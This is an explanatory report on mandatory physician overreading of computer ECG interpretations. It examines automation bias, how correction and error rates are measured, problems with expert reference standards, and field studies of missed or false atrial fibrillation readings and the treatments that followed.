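# Does mandatory human overread catch automated errors or just inherit them?

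## What is an overread, and who requires it?

An overread is a doctor's review of a computer's interpretation of an electrocardiogram (ECG or EKG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Most ECG machines sold today include software that interprets the recording and prints its conclusions, called the computer reading, almost at once. The doctor then confirms or changes this reading in a signed report. American cardiology societies call for an overread of every computer reading, and Medicare, the US public insurer mainly for older people, covers the interpretation of an ECG only when a physician does it.

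The practice is old and widespread. Smulyan (2018), in *The Computerized ECG*, put the number of computer readings in the United States at more than 100 million a year. *An Artificial Intelligence Analysis of Electrocardiograms for the Clinical Diagnosis*, a review of newer methods, puts the total number of ECGs recorded annually at around 300 million, more than cardiologists can easily report on.

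### What an ECG shows

An electrical impulse travels through the heart muscle with each heartbeat and makes it squeeze. Electrodes on the skin pick up the voltages, and the machine draws them as waves. A standard recording lasts ten seconds and uses ten electrodes to produce twelve views of the heart, called leads, six from the limbs and six from the chest.

In a healthy heart, every beat produces the same shapes. The P wave comes first, as the impulse spreads through the two upper chambers (the atria). The QRS complex, a tall narrow spike, appears as the impulse spreads through the lower chambers (the ventricles), which do most of the pumping. The T wave follows as the ventricles recover. Doctors also look at the ST segment, the normally level line from the end of the QRS complex to the start of the T wave, and the QT interval, which runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the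 T wave.

A reader uses these shapes to work out the rhythm, the conduction of the impulse and the state of the heart muscle. A P wave before every QRS complex, at a steady pace, usually means normal (sinus) rhythm. In atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm that doctors often treat with blood thinners, the P waves disappear and the beats come at uneven intervals. A long gap between the P wave and the QRS complex, or a wide QRS complex, points to slow or blocked conduction. A raised ST segment can mean that an artery feeding the heart has just closed, an emergency called an ST-elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI). A long QT interval, which some drugs can cause, is a sign of risk for dangerous rhythms.

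The vocabulary of a report is fairly standard. *Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram part II* (Mason, Hancock and Gettes, 2007) lists 117 primary statements, from "Normal ECG" through "Atrial fibrillation" and "Left bundle-branch block" to "Anterior MI", a heart attack in the front wall. Readers can qualify a statement with words such as "possible" or "borderline". The list also includes a code for a changed interpretation of an unchanged tracing, meaning that two readers disagreed.

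### How a program produces a reading

Kligfield, Gettes and colleagues (2007), in *Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram part I*, describe how conventional software gets from voltages to a diagnosis:

1. The machine samples the signal and filters it, to take out the slow drift that breathing causes and the fast noise from muscles and power lines.
2. The program finds the individual beats, sets aside the unusual ones, and lines up the rest to form one average or median beat for each lead.
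3. It locates the points where each wave in that representative beat begins and ends.
4. It measures the heights of the waves and the intervals between them.
5. It applies diagnostic criteria to the measurements and prints the matching statements.

The criteria in the last step are often fixed rules. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* gives a simple example, in which the program measures the PR interval, from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex, and prints "first degree heart block" if it exceeds 200 milliseconds. With this threshold, two recordings of the same patient measuring 198 and 202 milliseconds get different diagnoses. Other programs reduce this problem by estimating the probability of a diagnosis from a database of well-documented cases, although many still need a cut-off for deciding what to print.

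Mistakes can enter before the rules are applied. A badly chosen filter can distort the ST segment, and a chest electrode two centimeters out of place can produce a false sign of a heart attack. Manufacturers also measure differently, and Kligfield and colleagues cite a 1985 European comparison in which ten systems disagreed by enough to alter diagnoses. They add that software which takes the earliest start and latest end of a wave across all leads can measure a longer interval than a human overreader would accept by eye. So a doctor and a program may disagree about the same tracing even if neither has made a mistake.

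Deep-learning readers don't use the handwritten criteria. Instead, a neural network trains on thousands of ECGs, often on the raw waveform, and derives its own complex criteria for each diagnosis. Many clinical workflows still rely on rule-based software followed by a clinician's overread, according to *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* (Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz, 2026).

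To count a program's errors, researchers need a reference standard, an answer they treat as correct. They usually use the agreed judgment of expert readers. *Automated ECG Interpretation* (2021), a history co-written by Peter Macfarlane of the University of Glasgow, describes a European test of the programs on 1,220 patients whose clinical condition was documented. The organizers scored each program twice, once against the clinical diagnosis and once against a panel of eight cardiologists. Programs with classical fixed criteria agreed better with the cardiologists, while programs built on probabilities agreed better with the patients' actual conditions. The two standards can differ because, for example, a patient with a thickened heart may have an ECG that looks normal. If a cardiologist deletes a computer's statement of thickening in such a patient, the report will match expert opinion but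 be wrong about the patient's condition.

In *Competency in interpretation of 12-lead electrocardiograms* (2003), Salerno and colleagues reviewed the published evidence and found that software and physicians of every specialty often made errors, and that cardiologists disagreed substantially with one another.

### From recording to signed report

Suppose a patient arrives at an emergency department with chest pain. A technician records an ECG, and the machine prints the tracing with the computer reading on it. The doctor who ordered the test looks at the page within minutes. This doctor can examine the patient, knows the symptoms, and may start treatment or send the patient home based on what the page shows.

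Meanwhile, the recording goes into the hospital's archive as a preliminary report. An overreading cardiologist later reviews the tracing and the computer's statements, edits the text or leaves it unchanged, and signs the report, which makes it official. The cardiologist often does not know the patient and does not have to be in the building. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, has billing instructions for doctors who interpret an ECG from a distant site.

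*Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) documents this sequence at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, which recorded 769,088 resting ECGs between 2011 and 2023. Software from GE Healthcare writes the preliminary report there, and physicians make corrections as free text, so they have to type only when they disagree with the software. A small number of the 104 physicians in the final sample had read the vast majority of the hospital's ECGs, and the researchers had to sample from the eight busiest to keep them from dominating the results.

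Who checks the computer's ECG reading varies by setting. At NewYork-Presbyterian/Weill Cornell, an attending cardiologist checks every one. In Britain, Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, interviewed an emergency physician who signs off the department's ECGs when in charge of the shift, so the second reader there works alongside the first. A Japanese task force notes in its *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram* that non-specialists, including general practitioners and paramedical staff, also use automated results, some of them from routine health checks.

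An overread can change the patient's treatment if the cardiologist signs it before treatment begins. If the cardiologist signs the next day, the overread corrects the record but helps the patient only if somebody tells the ordering doctor or calls the patient back. Until the cardiologist signs, the ordering doctor is the only human check on the machine, whatever the hospital's policy on official reports.

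### How the overread became a requirement

Computer interpretation of ECGs began in Washington, DC, in 1957, when Hubert Pipberger, a cardiologist at the Veterans Administration hospital, started work with a special three-lead recording. In 1959 Cesar Caceres and a team at the National Institutes of Health began working with the ordinary 12-lead ECG, programming the criteria that clinicians already used. Early systems were laborious. When Glasgow Royal Infirmary introduced computer interpretation around 1971, each analysis took about a minute and required two technicians, one to mind a tape recorder and the other to watch the signal on an oscilloscope.

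The technique spread once the computer could fit inside the recorder. According to a German review, *Artificial intelligence-based ECG analysis*, the first commercial algorithm built into an ECG machine was Marquette's 12SL program of 1980. Marquette released an archive system in the mid-1980s. GE later took over the product line, and Cedars-Sinai was still running versions of 12SL in 2023.

Human overreading is about as old as the commercial software. In an August statement, NewYork-Presbyterian (2005) reported that its cardiologists had been checking every computer-based ECG for more than 25 years. Paul Kligfield, the cardiologist behind the hospital's study of rhythm errors, said in the statement that overreading "remains mandatory" and that its purpose is "to verify or correct" the computer's diagnosis.

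Kligfield was also first author of the national statement that followed in March 2007 from the American Heart Association, the American College of Cardiology and the Heart Rhythm Society. Under its recommendation, computer interpretation is an adjunct to the human reader, and "all computer-based reports require physician overreading". *Computer Interpreted Electrocardiograms Benefits and Limitations* (2017), a review in the College's journal, repeated the advice and called confirmation by an experienced reader essential.

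The 2007 committee's reason was accuracy. In the European test, the programs classified a median of 91.3% of ECGs correctly, compared with 96.0% for the cardiologists. The committee also cited Salerno's review, which had found that programs generally did worse than expert readers on individual diagnoses. Both comparisons were between programs working alone and experts working alone. An overreading cardiologist starts from the program's answer, so the 96.0% figure applies to overreading only if seeing that answer does not impair the cardiologist's judgment. The committee did cite evidence from Salerno's review that doctors performed better with the computer's help, but those doctors were less expert readers.

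Professional societies can recommend a physician overread, but insurers can refuse to pay without one. CMS's *Electrocardiographic Services* (2004), Medicare's national coverage policy, accepts computer analysis of ECGs but limits coverage to "review and interpretation of EKGs only by a physician". An earlier rule, reproduced by the American College of Emergency Physicians as *CMS Final Rule on X-Ray/EKG Interpretations*, applied to services from January 1, 1996. It addressed emergency rooms, where the ordering doctor and a cardiologist might both bill for reading the same tracing. Medicare would normally pay for one interpretation, the one that contributed to diagnosis and treatment. CMS contrasted a reading made while the doctor is treating the patient with one performed "hours or days after the beneficiary is sent home". It also warned hospitals that it might regard their "official interpretation"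 as "for quality control and liability purposes only", a service to the hospital rather than the patient.

That warning had limits because if only one bill arrived, Medicare would pay it and presume that the reading had served the patient. A cardiologist who signed the next morning could therefore still collect the fee if the emergency doctor did not claim it. *X-rays or EKGs Furnished to Emergency Room Patients* (2020), guidance from the Medicare contractor Palmetto GBA, still describes the same one-payment rule and intent.

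Medicare also requires a written report for the patient's record before it pays separately for an "interpretation and report". It treats a "review" as part of the ordinary visit fee. In its *X Ray EKG FAQ*, the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) advises members that the words "ECG normal" are not enough.

Cardiologists had argued that their training made them better qualified to interpret ECGs, but the agency found no legal basis for reserving the work to them and told its contractors to disregard specialty when choosing which bill to pay. According to *Isolated T Wave Inversion in Lead aVL*, the professional bodies set the standard for competence at 500 supervised readings in training and 100 a year afterwards. Salerno and colleagues found no evidence for any particular minimum.

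All of these requirements concern who reads the ECG and what the reader writes down. Neither the coverage policy nor the emergency-room rule requires the physician to study the tracing before the computer's statements, or requires hospitals to measure how many wrong statements the physician catches. A physician can meet the payment conditions with a complete written report that repeats the computer's mistake.

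### The two kinds of error, and the risk of agreeing with them

A computer reading can report a finding the patient does not have (a false positive) or miss one the patient does have (a false negative). Kligfield used atrial fibrillation to illustrate both in the 2005 statement: software can miss it, which may delay the blood thinners that prevent clots, or report it in a patient with a different rhythm, which may lead to the wrong treatment. An overreader can catch a false positive by checking the printed finding against the tracing, but catching a false negative requires finding something the printout does not mention.

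Kligfield also warned of "an over-reliance on computer interpretation". Researchers use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of checking the evidence oneself. It can affect both the ordering doctor in a hurry and the cardiologist with a long queue of reports to sign.

Most of the 23 British clinicians whom Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues interviewed did not trust the computer's ECG reading. Several had learned early in their careers to ignore it, and the few who used it mainly compared it with their own findings. But these are clinicians' beliefs about their own habits, and one account suggests that the printed reading is hard to ignore. A junior doctor described being "terrified" when the machine printed "STEMI" on an ECG and the doctor could not see one anywhere in the tracing.

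The signature on a finished report doesn't show whether the doctor read the tracing afresh or skimmed the computer's printed interpretation and agreed. The cardiology societies ask for an overread so that the doctor will catch the computer's mistakes. A mistake the doctor misses enters the medical record under a physician's name, and the next doctor to open the file has less reason to doubt it than when it was only a computer's suggestion.

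## How can a reviewer who corrects be told from one who ratifies?

When a doctor signs a computer reading without changing it, either the software was right or the doctor missed its mistake. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a large set of reports, a way to know which computer readings were wrong, and a record of what the doctor did with each reading.

Three numbers describe the review. The machine's error rate, *e*, is the share of computer readings that are wrong. The correction rate, *c*, is the share of those wrong readings that the reviewer corrects, and *s* is the share of right readings that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. A doctor who signs every reading without checking it has a *c* and an *s* of zero.

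### Counting errors before and after review

Some errors in the finished reports come from the machine and some from the reviewer:

errors after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*s*

The edit rate, the share of all computer readings that the reviewer changes, uses the same three numbers:

edit rate = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*s*

Both formulas ignore wrong readings that the reviewer changes to other wrong ones.

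Suppose the software reads 1,000 ECGs and gets 100 wrong. The reviewer corrects 75 of those errors but makes 18 of the 900 correct readings wrong. That is 93 edits, an edit rate of 9.3%. The review cuts the error rate from 10% to 4.3%, leaving 43 errors. The software made 25 of these, and the reviewer introduced the other 18, about two-fifths.

Review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more readings than they spoil. In this example, the reviewer would have to spoil 75 right readings to cancel out the benefit. With more accurate software, far fewer would cancel it out. If the software is wrong only 1% of the time, and the same reviewer corrects 75% of its errors and spoils 2% of its right readings, review raises the number of errors from 10 per 1,000 to about 22.

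The edit rate alone is not enough to determine any of this, because many combinations of *e*, *c* and *s* produce the same rate. The second and third rows below have identical edit rates, but the third leaves five times as many errors.

| Per 1,000 reports | Machine errors | Corrected | Spoiled | Edits | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine wrong 10%, 75% corrected, 2% spoiled | 100 | 75 | 18 | 93 | 43 |
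| Machine wrong 5%, 75% corrected, none spoiled | 50 | 37.5 | 0 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| Machine wrong 10%, 37.5% corrected, none spoiled | 100 | 37.5 | 0 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| Machine wrong 1%, 75% corrected, 2% spoiled | 10 | 7.5 | 19.8 | 27.3 | 22.3 |

Edit rates are popular because a hospital can calculate them from its archive without asking anyone to reread an ECG. At Cedars-Sinai, Chiu and colleagues found that physicians had modified 31.3% of 159,630 reports. They counted any difference in the text, so rewording a sentence counted the same as deleting a diagnosis of heart attack. They also excluded physicians who had changed more than 95% of their reports, a rate that probably reflects a doctor's taste in wording more than the software's performance. Without a reference standard, we cannot tell how many of the modified reports had errors corrected, had correct readings made wrong, or were only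 reworded.

### Errors the reader would have made anyway

Even a known correction rate does not show whether the computer reading influenced the doctor. Doctors miss some machine errors because the ECG is difficult to read. Extra beats can make a normal rhythm look irregular, and small P waves are easy to overlook, so a doctor who never saw the computer reading might also report atrial fibrillation. This is a shared error, whereas an induced error is one the doctor would have avoided without the computer reading, and only induced errors are evidence of automation bias.

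When the software printed atrial fibrillation and the doctor signed it, the archive doesn't show whether the doctor would have corrected an error or ratified it. The doctor can only guess afterwards what he or she would have concluded from the tracing alone.

To estimate how many inherited errors are shared and how many are induced, researchers can give the same ECGs to comparable doctors who do not see the computer reading. In the first example, the reviewer let 25 of the 100 machine errors through. If doctors without the printout make the same mistakes on 15 of those 100 ECGs, about 15 of the inherited errors are shared and 10 are induced. If they make the same mistakes on 25, the ECGs were hard and the printout did no net harm.

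The subtraction works for a group of errors but cannot identify which ones were induced. It also gives a net figure, because an implausible printed diagnosis may prompt some doctors to look harder and avoid a mistake. An unaided doctor's mistake counts as shared only if it matches the software's, so the unaided doctors' overall error rate can overstate the shared part.

*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) describes a randomized trial by Tsai and colleagues that compared how well internal medicine residents read ECGs with and without a computer's reading. The residents read two equally difficult sets of ECGs. One group saw the computer's readings on the first set only and the other group on the second set only, so each ECG was read under both conditions, and each resident worked under both. When the computer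 was wrong, residents were right 48% of the time if they saw its reading and 57% if they didn't, so many of the errors they made after seeing a wrong reading were probably not caused by it.

### Who decides which readings were wrong?

All of these calculations rest on the experts' reference standard. How much experts agree depends heavily on what they have to agree about.

In *Potential Benefits Of A Computer ECG Interpretation System For Primary Care Physicians*, Grauer, Kravitz and colleagues (1989) had two expert readers write full interpretations of 115 ECGs from a Florida community hospital. The two agreed on every finding, and on how likely each one was, in only 25 cases (22%). They differed on three or more findings in 33. Many of the differences came from terminology or competing diagnostic criteria, and most had little clinical importance. The experts agreed on all eight probable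 or definite acute heart attacks. But at least one expert mentioned a thickened left ventricle on 47 ECGs, and both did so on only 23.

A narrower question does not always produce agreement. *Reliability of single-lead electrocardiogram interpretation to detect atrial fibrillation* (Hibbitt, Brimicombe and colleagues, 2024) compared two highly experienced cardiologists looking for one condition in recordings from a handheld device, taken in a British screening study. They agreed on 86.1% of 1,843 ECGs but on only 66.3% of 190 participants. Both diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 44 people, and they contradicted each other outright on another 31.

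These recordings were difficult to read because the device records one lead instead of twelve, patients used it at home, and software and a nurse had already filtered out most of the easy cases. Hibbitt and colleagues contrast this with an earlier screening trial in which 93% of the 2,592 twelve-lead ECGs were normal and cardiologists disagreed about atrial fibrillation on only 7. ECGs on which a reviewer and a computer disagree are probably more like the difficult recordings.

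The choice of expert can then change a study's result. One of the two cardiologists diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 72 participants and the other in 50. If the second cardiologist's opinion is the reference standard, 26 of the first one's 72 diagnoses are false positives. If the first cardiologist's opinion is the standard, 5 of the second one's 50 diagnoses are false positives.

Readers also disagree widely about acute coronary syndrome, a sudden fall in the heart's blood supply. In *Acute Coronary Syndrome Risk Prediction Using Portable Cable-Free ECG Device*, agreement between pairs of readers who saw only the ECG ranged from 0.237 to 0.809, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Individual readers ruled out the syndrome in 40% to 90% of the patients who did not have it.

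A panel can resolve such differences, but if its members have seen the computer's reading, the standard they set may contain the computer's errors. In *Deep learning-based analysis of 12-lead electrocardiograms in school-age children*, Toba, Mitani and colleagues (2025) tested conventional software and a new neural network against three pediatric cardiologists. The cardiologists' first readings matched on 222 of 310 ECGs, and they settled the rest by discussion. They could see the conventional software's measurements and suggested diagnoses throughout.

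The panel did not accept everything the software printed, upholding only 38% of the 208 ECGs it flagged as abnormal. The weakness is in the ECGs that the software passed as normal, because the panel discussed an ECG only if at least one member had found an abnormality. If the software and all three cardiologists missed an abnormality, the ECG would have counted as normal, which would have inflated the software's measured sensitivity (the share of abnormal ECGs it caught) of 95%.

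Grauer and colleagues measured how much experts change their interpretations after seeing a computer's. Two experts wrote their own interpretations, then received the computer's and could revise. They altered 90 of their 230 readings, making 114 separate changes. Of these changes, 79% brought them closer to the computer's interpretation, and only six were clinically important. About 63% also brought the two experts closer to each other, but this doesn't necessarily mean they became more accurate, because two people who move toward the same printout will tend to agree more whether or not it is right.

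The effect on a correction rate can be large. In the first example, the reviewer corrected 75 of 100 machine errors. Suppose a panel that has seen the printout accepts 20 of the 25 errors the reviewer missed, perhaps because the same difficult ECGs mislead everyone. The study will then report that the reviewer corrected 75 of 80 machine errors, a rate of 94% instead of 75%. It will also count 23 errors after review instead of 43.

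The obvious remedy is to hide the computer's answer from the panel. In *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department*, five emergency specialists read the tracings without seeing the AI's output or the patients' symptoms or outcomes, and decided by majority vote. A cardiologist settled the ECGs with no majority and rechecked a random sample of those the majority had called negative, which gave some protection against errors that most of the panel shared.

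A clinical standard, like the one in the European test, does not rely on expert opinion. Willems, Abreulima and colleagues (1991) reported in *The Diagnostic Performance of Computer-programs for the Interpretation of Electrocardiograms* that the median cardiologist in that test classified 76.3% of cases correctly and the median program 69.7%. The 96.0% and 91.3% that the 2007 American committee quoted are specificities from the same test, the share of people without disease whom the readers correctly cleared. The median cardiologist detected only 46.6% of cases of thickening in the right ventricle, some of which may not have been visible on the ECG.

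Grauer and colleagues point out that rhythm and conduction problems often have no adequate test outside the ECG. Studies of atrial fibrillation therefore have to rely on expert readers.

### What field records and experiments can measure

Field studies record what doctors do in ordinary work, but rereading every ECG is expensive, so researchers usually check part of the archive. Of 13,011 patients who had ECGs at Swedish primary care centers over six months, Lindow and colleagues selected the 988 whose computer reading mentioned atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, a related rhythm, and had experts reread those ECGs. Where the experts found the computer wrong, the researchers checked the patient's record for what the doctor had written and whether treatment had followed.

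This design gives a correction rate for one type of false positive, here 53%. It cannot give *s*, because the researchers did not look up what doctors had done with the 899 readings that were right. It also does not cover false negatives, because every ECG in the set had a computer diagnosis of atrial fibrillation or flutter. Any patient whose atrial fibrillation the software missed was among the 12,000 or so left out. The reference standard could also miss false positives, because a third expert reviewed only the ECGs classed as incorrect. If the first two experts wrongly accepted a computer diagnosis, nobody checked it again.

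No field record contains the reading that the doctor would have made without the printout, so it takes an experiment to separate errors the doctor would have made anyway from errors the printout induced. One option is to have the same readers interpret each ECG before and after seeing the computer's answer. Milliken, Pipberger and colleagues (1983), in *The impact of an ECG computer analysis program on the cardiologist's interpretation*, did this with nine experienced readers and 180 patients, whose diagnoses came from evidence independent of the ECG. The readers' average accuracy rose from 54% to 62% when they received the computer report. The computer alone was right in 76% of cases.

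The printout clearly helped these readers, but they would have scored higher by signing it unchanged. The computer scored 76% and the readers using its printout scored 62%, so for every 100 ECGs they changed 14 more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The scoring may explain part of that gap, because it counted only high-probability statements and could have penalized a reader for writing "possible" beside the right diagnosis. The averages also do not show how many errors the printout induced, since they give only the overall gain.

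Before-and-after studies may also understate how often overreaders agree with the computer, as Grauer and colleagues acknowledge of their own. Readers who have already written down an answer may defend it, whereas an overreader sees the computer's reading from the start. Some of the changes readers make may also come from looking at the ECG twice. Randomizing readers to work with or without the printout avoids both problems.

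In a randomized experiment, the researchers choose the ECGs and can include far more wrong computer readings than a hospital would see, so the error count is a poor guide to errors in practice. Readers may also be more careful when they know someone is testing them. The difference between the two groups is more informative than either group's score.

Experiments can also measure what reviewers decide to do after the reading. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, randomized residents to see an ECG with or without a wrong computer reading. The wrong reading had no effect on how the residents interpreted the ECG, but 30% of those who saw it recommended a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of the others. A study that compared only their interpretations would have missed this difference.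 The trial used a single ECG, so the size of the difference may not hold for other cases.

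## How many wrong computer readings do doctors correct in practice?

In four field studies, doctors corrected between 53% and 92% of the computer's errors about atrial fibrillation. Researchers have concentrated on this rhythm because mistakes about it are common and can change a patient's treatment. It is also easy to study, because searching an ECG archive for "atrial fibrillation" finds every recording on which the computer reported it.

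### Four counts of corrected readings

Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, reinterpreted 2,298 ECGs, from 1,085 patients, that a hospital's software had labeled as atrial fibrillation. The software was wrong on 442 ECGs from 382 patients. According to those patients' medical records, the doctor who ordered the ECG did not correct the error in 92 of the 382 (24%), so the correction rate was 76%.

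The error rate in this study depends on whether we count ECGs or patients. The software misread 442 ECGs, or 19% of the total, but these came from 382 people, or 35% of the patients. People who really had atrial fibrillation probably had more ECGs each, which added many correct readings to the total. Patients with a false reading averaged only 1.2 false readings each.

Some later accounts of the study are wrong. In *Will You Tell Them When They Are Wrong?*, an editorial on automation bias, Bittencourt (2025) writes that doctors failed to correct more than two-thirds of the false readings and that a third of the false readings led to inappropriate drugs. The study's figures are 24% and 10%. For this passage, the editorial cites two works on people monitoring automated systems, one of them in a flight simulator, instead of the 2004 study. The 76% that doctors corrected may have been misreported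 as the share they missed.

*Erroneous computer electrocardiogram interpretation of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, 2012) counted missed cases as well as false ones, because two cardiologists reread all 10,279 ECGs in the collection. Atrial fibrillation was present, or the computer had reported it, on 1,057 ECGs from 409 patients. The computer was right on 840 of these. It reported atrial fibrillation falsely on 98 and missed it on 119, usually by naming a different fast rhythm. Of the 217 errors, only 17 (7.8%) went uncorrected.

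Lindow and colleagues found the lowest correction rate, in Swedish primary care. The software was wrong about 89 of 988 patients, made up of 62 of the 908 it had labeled with atrial fibrillation (7%) and 27 of the 80 it had labeled with atrial flutter (34%). The records contained the doctor's own interpretation for 77 of the 89 patients. The doctor had corrected the computer's diagnosis in 41 of those cases (53%) and accepted it in 36. The doctors' conclusions in the other 12 cases are unknown, so the true rate could be anywhere from 46%, if they corrected none, to 60%, if they corrected all 12.

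The fourth count comes from a test of new software. In *A deep neural network for 12-lead electrocardiogram interpretation outperforms a conventional algorithm*, Smith, Rapin and colleagues (2019) ran a neural network on 24,123 consecutive ECGs that a conventional program had read and physicians had then overread. One program or the other reported atrial fibrillation on 858 ECGs, and the researchers compared the readings of a random 500 of these with expert interpretations. The conventional program was right on 80.2% of the 500, and the physicians who reviewed its readings were right on 90.0%. The physicians were right on 62% of the ECGs that the conventional program got wrong.

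We can estimate from these percentages how often physicians changed a correct reading to a wrong one, which the other three studies did not report. The program got about 99 of the 500 ECGs wrong. The physicians corrected about 61 of those errors and left 38. But there were about 50 errors after review, so the physicians must have introduced roughly 12, about a quarter of the total, by changing about 3% of the 401 readings that the program had right.

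| Study | Setting and reader | Unit counted | Wrong computer readings | Left uncorrected | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogun and colleagues | Hospital; ordering doctor | Patients with a false reading of atrial fibrillation | 382 of 1,085 | 92 | 76% |
| Bae and colleagues | Hospital; ordering doctor or a repeat computer ECG | ECGs with false or missed atrial fibrillation | 217 of 1,057 | 17 | 92% |
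| Lindow and colleagues | Primary care; primary care doctor, sometimes with a cardiologist's advice | Patients (first ECG only) with a false reading of atrial fibrillation or flutter | 89 of 988, with the doctor's reading on file for 77 | 36 of 77 | 53% |
| Smith and colleagues | Routine overreading; physician | ECGs that at least one of two programs labeled as atrial fibrillation | About 99 of 500 | About 38 | 62% |

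### Why the rates differ

The 92% of errors corrected in the Bae study includes both those the ordering doctor corrected and those followed by a repeat ECG that the computer read correctly. For example, if a patient moves during the first recording, the software may mistake the interference for atrial fibrillation. If a technician then records a cleaner ECG and the software reads it correctly, the error counts as corrected even if no doctor noticed it. The doctors' own correction rate was therefore lower than 92% unless they also corrected every error that a repeat ECG resolved.

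This study also included both false positives and missed cases, whereas the 2004 and Swedish studies covered only false positives. If all 17 uncorrected errors were among the 98 false positives, the correction rate for false positives was 83%. Lindow and colleagues quote 85% for the same study, which would fit if about 15 of the 17 were false positives. In that case, doctors and repeat ECGs resolved nearly all of the 119 missed cases. This is surprising, because a missed case gives the doctor no printed diagnosis of atrial fibrillation to question. Perhaps many of these patients had a fast heartbeat, which doctors would have investigated regardless of the computer reading.

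Researchers also have to judge from old records whether a doctor noticed an error, which is harder when the doctor wrote nothing about the rhythm. In the 2004 study, 90 of the 92 patients with an uncorrected reading had unnecessary tests, so the researchers may have identified some uncorrected errors by what the doctor did next. If so, a doctor who believed a false reading but took no action might have been counted as catching the error, and the 24% figure would be too low. The Swedish researchers looked for the doctor's written interpretation, so they could count a doctor who accepted the computer's diagnosis but did nothing about it.

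The readers also differed between the studies. Lindow and colleagues attribute their low correction rate partly to primary care, where doctors need such broad knowledge that they can't be expected to be highly skilled with ECGs. They add that several of the false readings were hard to recognize. About half involved extra heartbeats, so some of the 36 uncorrected errors were probably shared errors, which the doctors would have made anyway. The studies also differed in their patients, software and definitions, so comparing their hospital and primary care doctors gives only weak evidence about skill. Bogun and two colleagues later avoided much of this problem by comparing types of reader on ECGs from the 2004 study.

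Hospital doctors may also have had more chances to find a mistake. A hospital patient may have several ECGs in a few days or be on a continuous heart monitor. Almost half of the Swedish patients with a false reading had come for a scheduled visit, for example about high blood pressure or diabetes, and only 3% because of palpitations. Their doctors often had only a single ten-second recording. They could not dismiss a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation just because the patient felt well, since the condition often causes no symptoms.

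In nine of the Swedish cases, the primary care doctor asked a cardiologist for an opinion on the ECG, and all nine ended with the correct diagnosis. This doesn't mean that cardiologists catch every error, because a doctor who asks for a second opinion may already doubt the computer's reading, so the cardiologist knows to check it. If those nine cases are among the 41 corrections, the primary care doctors working alone corrected 32 of 68 errors, or 47%.

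Stoneman, Colbert and colleagues (2022), in *Consult requests by emergency department (ED) or medical teams*, reviewed 21 requests for advice sent to specialist cardiology nurses at Beaumont Hospital in Dublin over six months. In 19 of them, the software had falsely reported atrial fibrillation and the referring team had believed it. The nurse's review identified all 19 errors, so whether they count as corrected by human review depends on whether that second review is included. In the other two cases, the software had missed atrial flutter. All 21 computer reports were wrong, so the series probably left out patients whose atrial fibrillation was real, and it cannot give a correction rate.

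Chance explains only part of the spread in these rates. The Swedish rate of 53%, based on 77 cases, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 42% to 64%, which overlaps the interval of 52% to 71% that Smith and colleagues report for their rate of 62%. The interval for the 2004 study is about 72% to 80%, so its difference from the Swedish result is too large to attribute to small samples.

Many patients can still be left with a false diagnosis when doctors correct a high share of the computer's errors. In the 2004 study, 92 of the 1,085 patients whom the computer had labeled with atrial fibrillation, or 8.5%, kept a false label after the ordering doctor's review. In the Swedish study, 36 of 988 did, or 3.6%. That figure would rise to 4.9% if doctors also accepted the error in all 12 cases with no interpretation on file. The Swedish doctors corrected a smaller share of the errors, but their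 software had made far fewer. Part of this gap arises because the Swedish researchers counted only each patient's first ECG, while the 2004 study could include a patient based on any of several ECGs.

### What happened to the patients

In the 2004 study, 39 patients received inappropriate treatment, including blood thinners and antiarrhythmic drugs. Blood thinners raise the risk of bleeding, and a patient without atrial fibrillation takes on that risk without the protection against stroke. Antiarrhythmic drugs change the heart's electrical behavior and can set off dangerous rhythms. The 90 patients who had unnecessary tests were almost a quarter of everyone with a false reading.

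Lindow and colleagues recorded what happened in more detail. They left out any treatment or test for which the patient's record gave another reason. Because of the false reading, doctors:

- started 12 patients on blood thinners, one on a beta blocker and one on digoxin, two drugs that slow the heart
- referred one patient for cardioversion, a procedure to reset the heart's rhythm, usually with an electric shock
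- sent 10 patients to an emergency department and five to an internal medicine clinic
- ordered five heart ultrasounds, three portable recordings of the rhythm and one exercise test
- asked five patients to come back for another appointment

A similar share of false readings led to drug treatment in the two studies. In the 2004 study, 39 of 382 patients (10%) were treated, and in Sweden, 12 of 89 (13%) started blood thinners. Yet the Swedish doctors left almost twice the share of errors uncorrected. Many of them evidently accepted the computer's diagnosis without prescribing anything for it. The similar treatment rates could also mean that the 2004 researchers mainly detected the uncorrected errors that doctors had acted on.

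None of the 12 Swedish patients had a major bleed on record, but 12 patients are too few for this to be reassuring. Lindow and colleagues cite a rate of 2.9 to 4.3 major bleeds for every 100 patients taking blood thinners for a year. At that rate, 12 patients treated for a full year would have about 0.4 major bleeds in total, so zero is the most likely result even if the drugs were as risky for them as for anyone else. Bae and colleagues found inappropriate tests or treatment among their 17 uncorrected cases but no serious consequences, and that sample is also too small to be reassuring. Even a rare harm could affect many people in a country that records millions of ECGs a year.

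A false diagnosis can also stay in the record long after the visit. In the 2004 study, 43 patients received a final diagnosis of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, the kind that comes and goes, because of the computer's mistake. This diagnosis is hard to remove because a later ECG with a normal rhythm does not rule it out. The next doctor can reasonably assume the patient was between episodes. To find the mistake, someone has to reread the original tracing.

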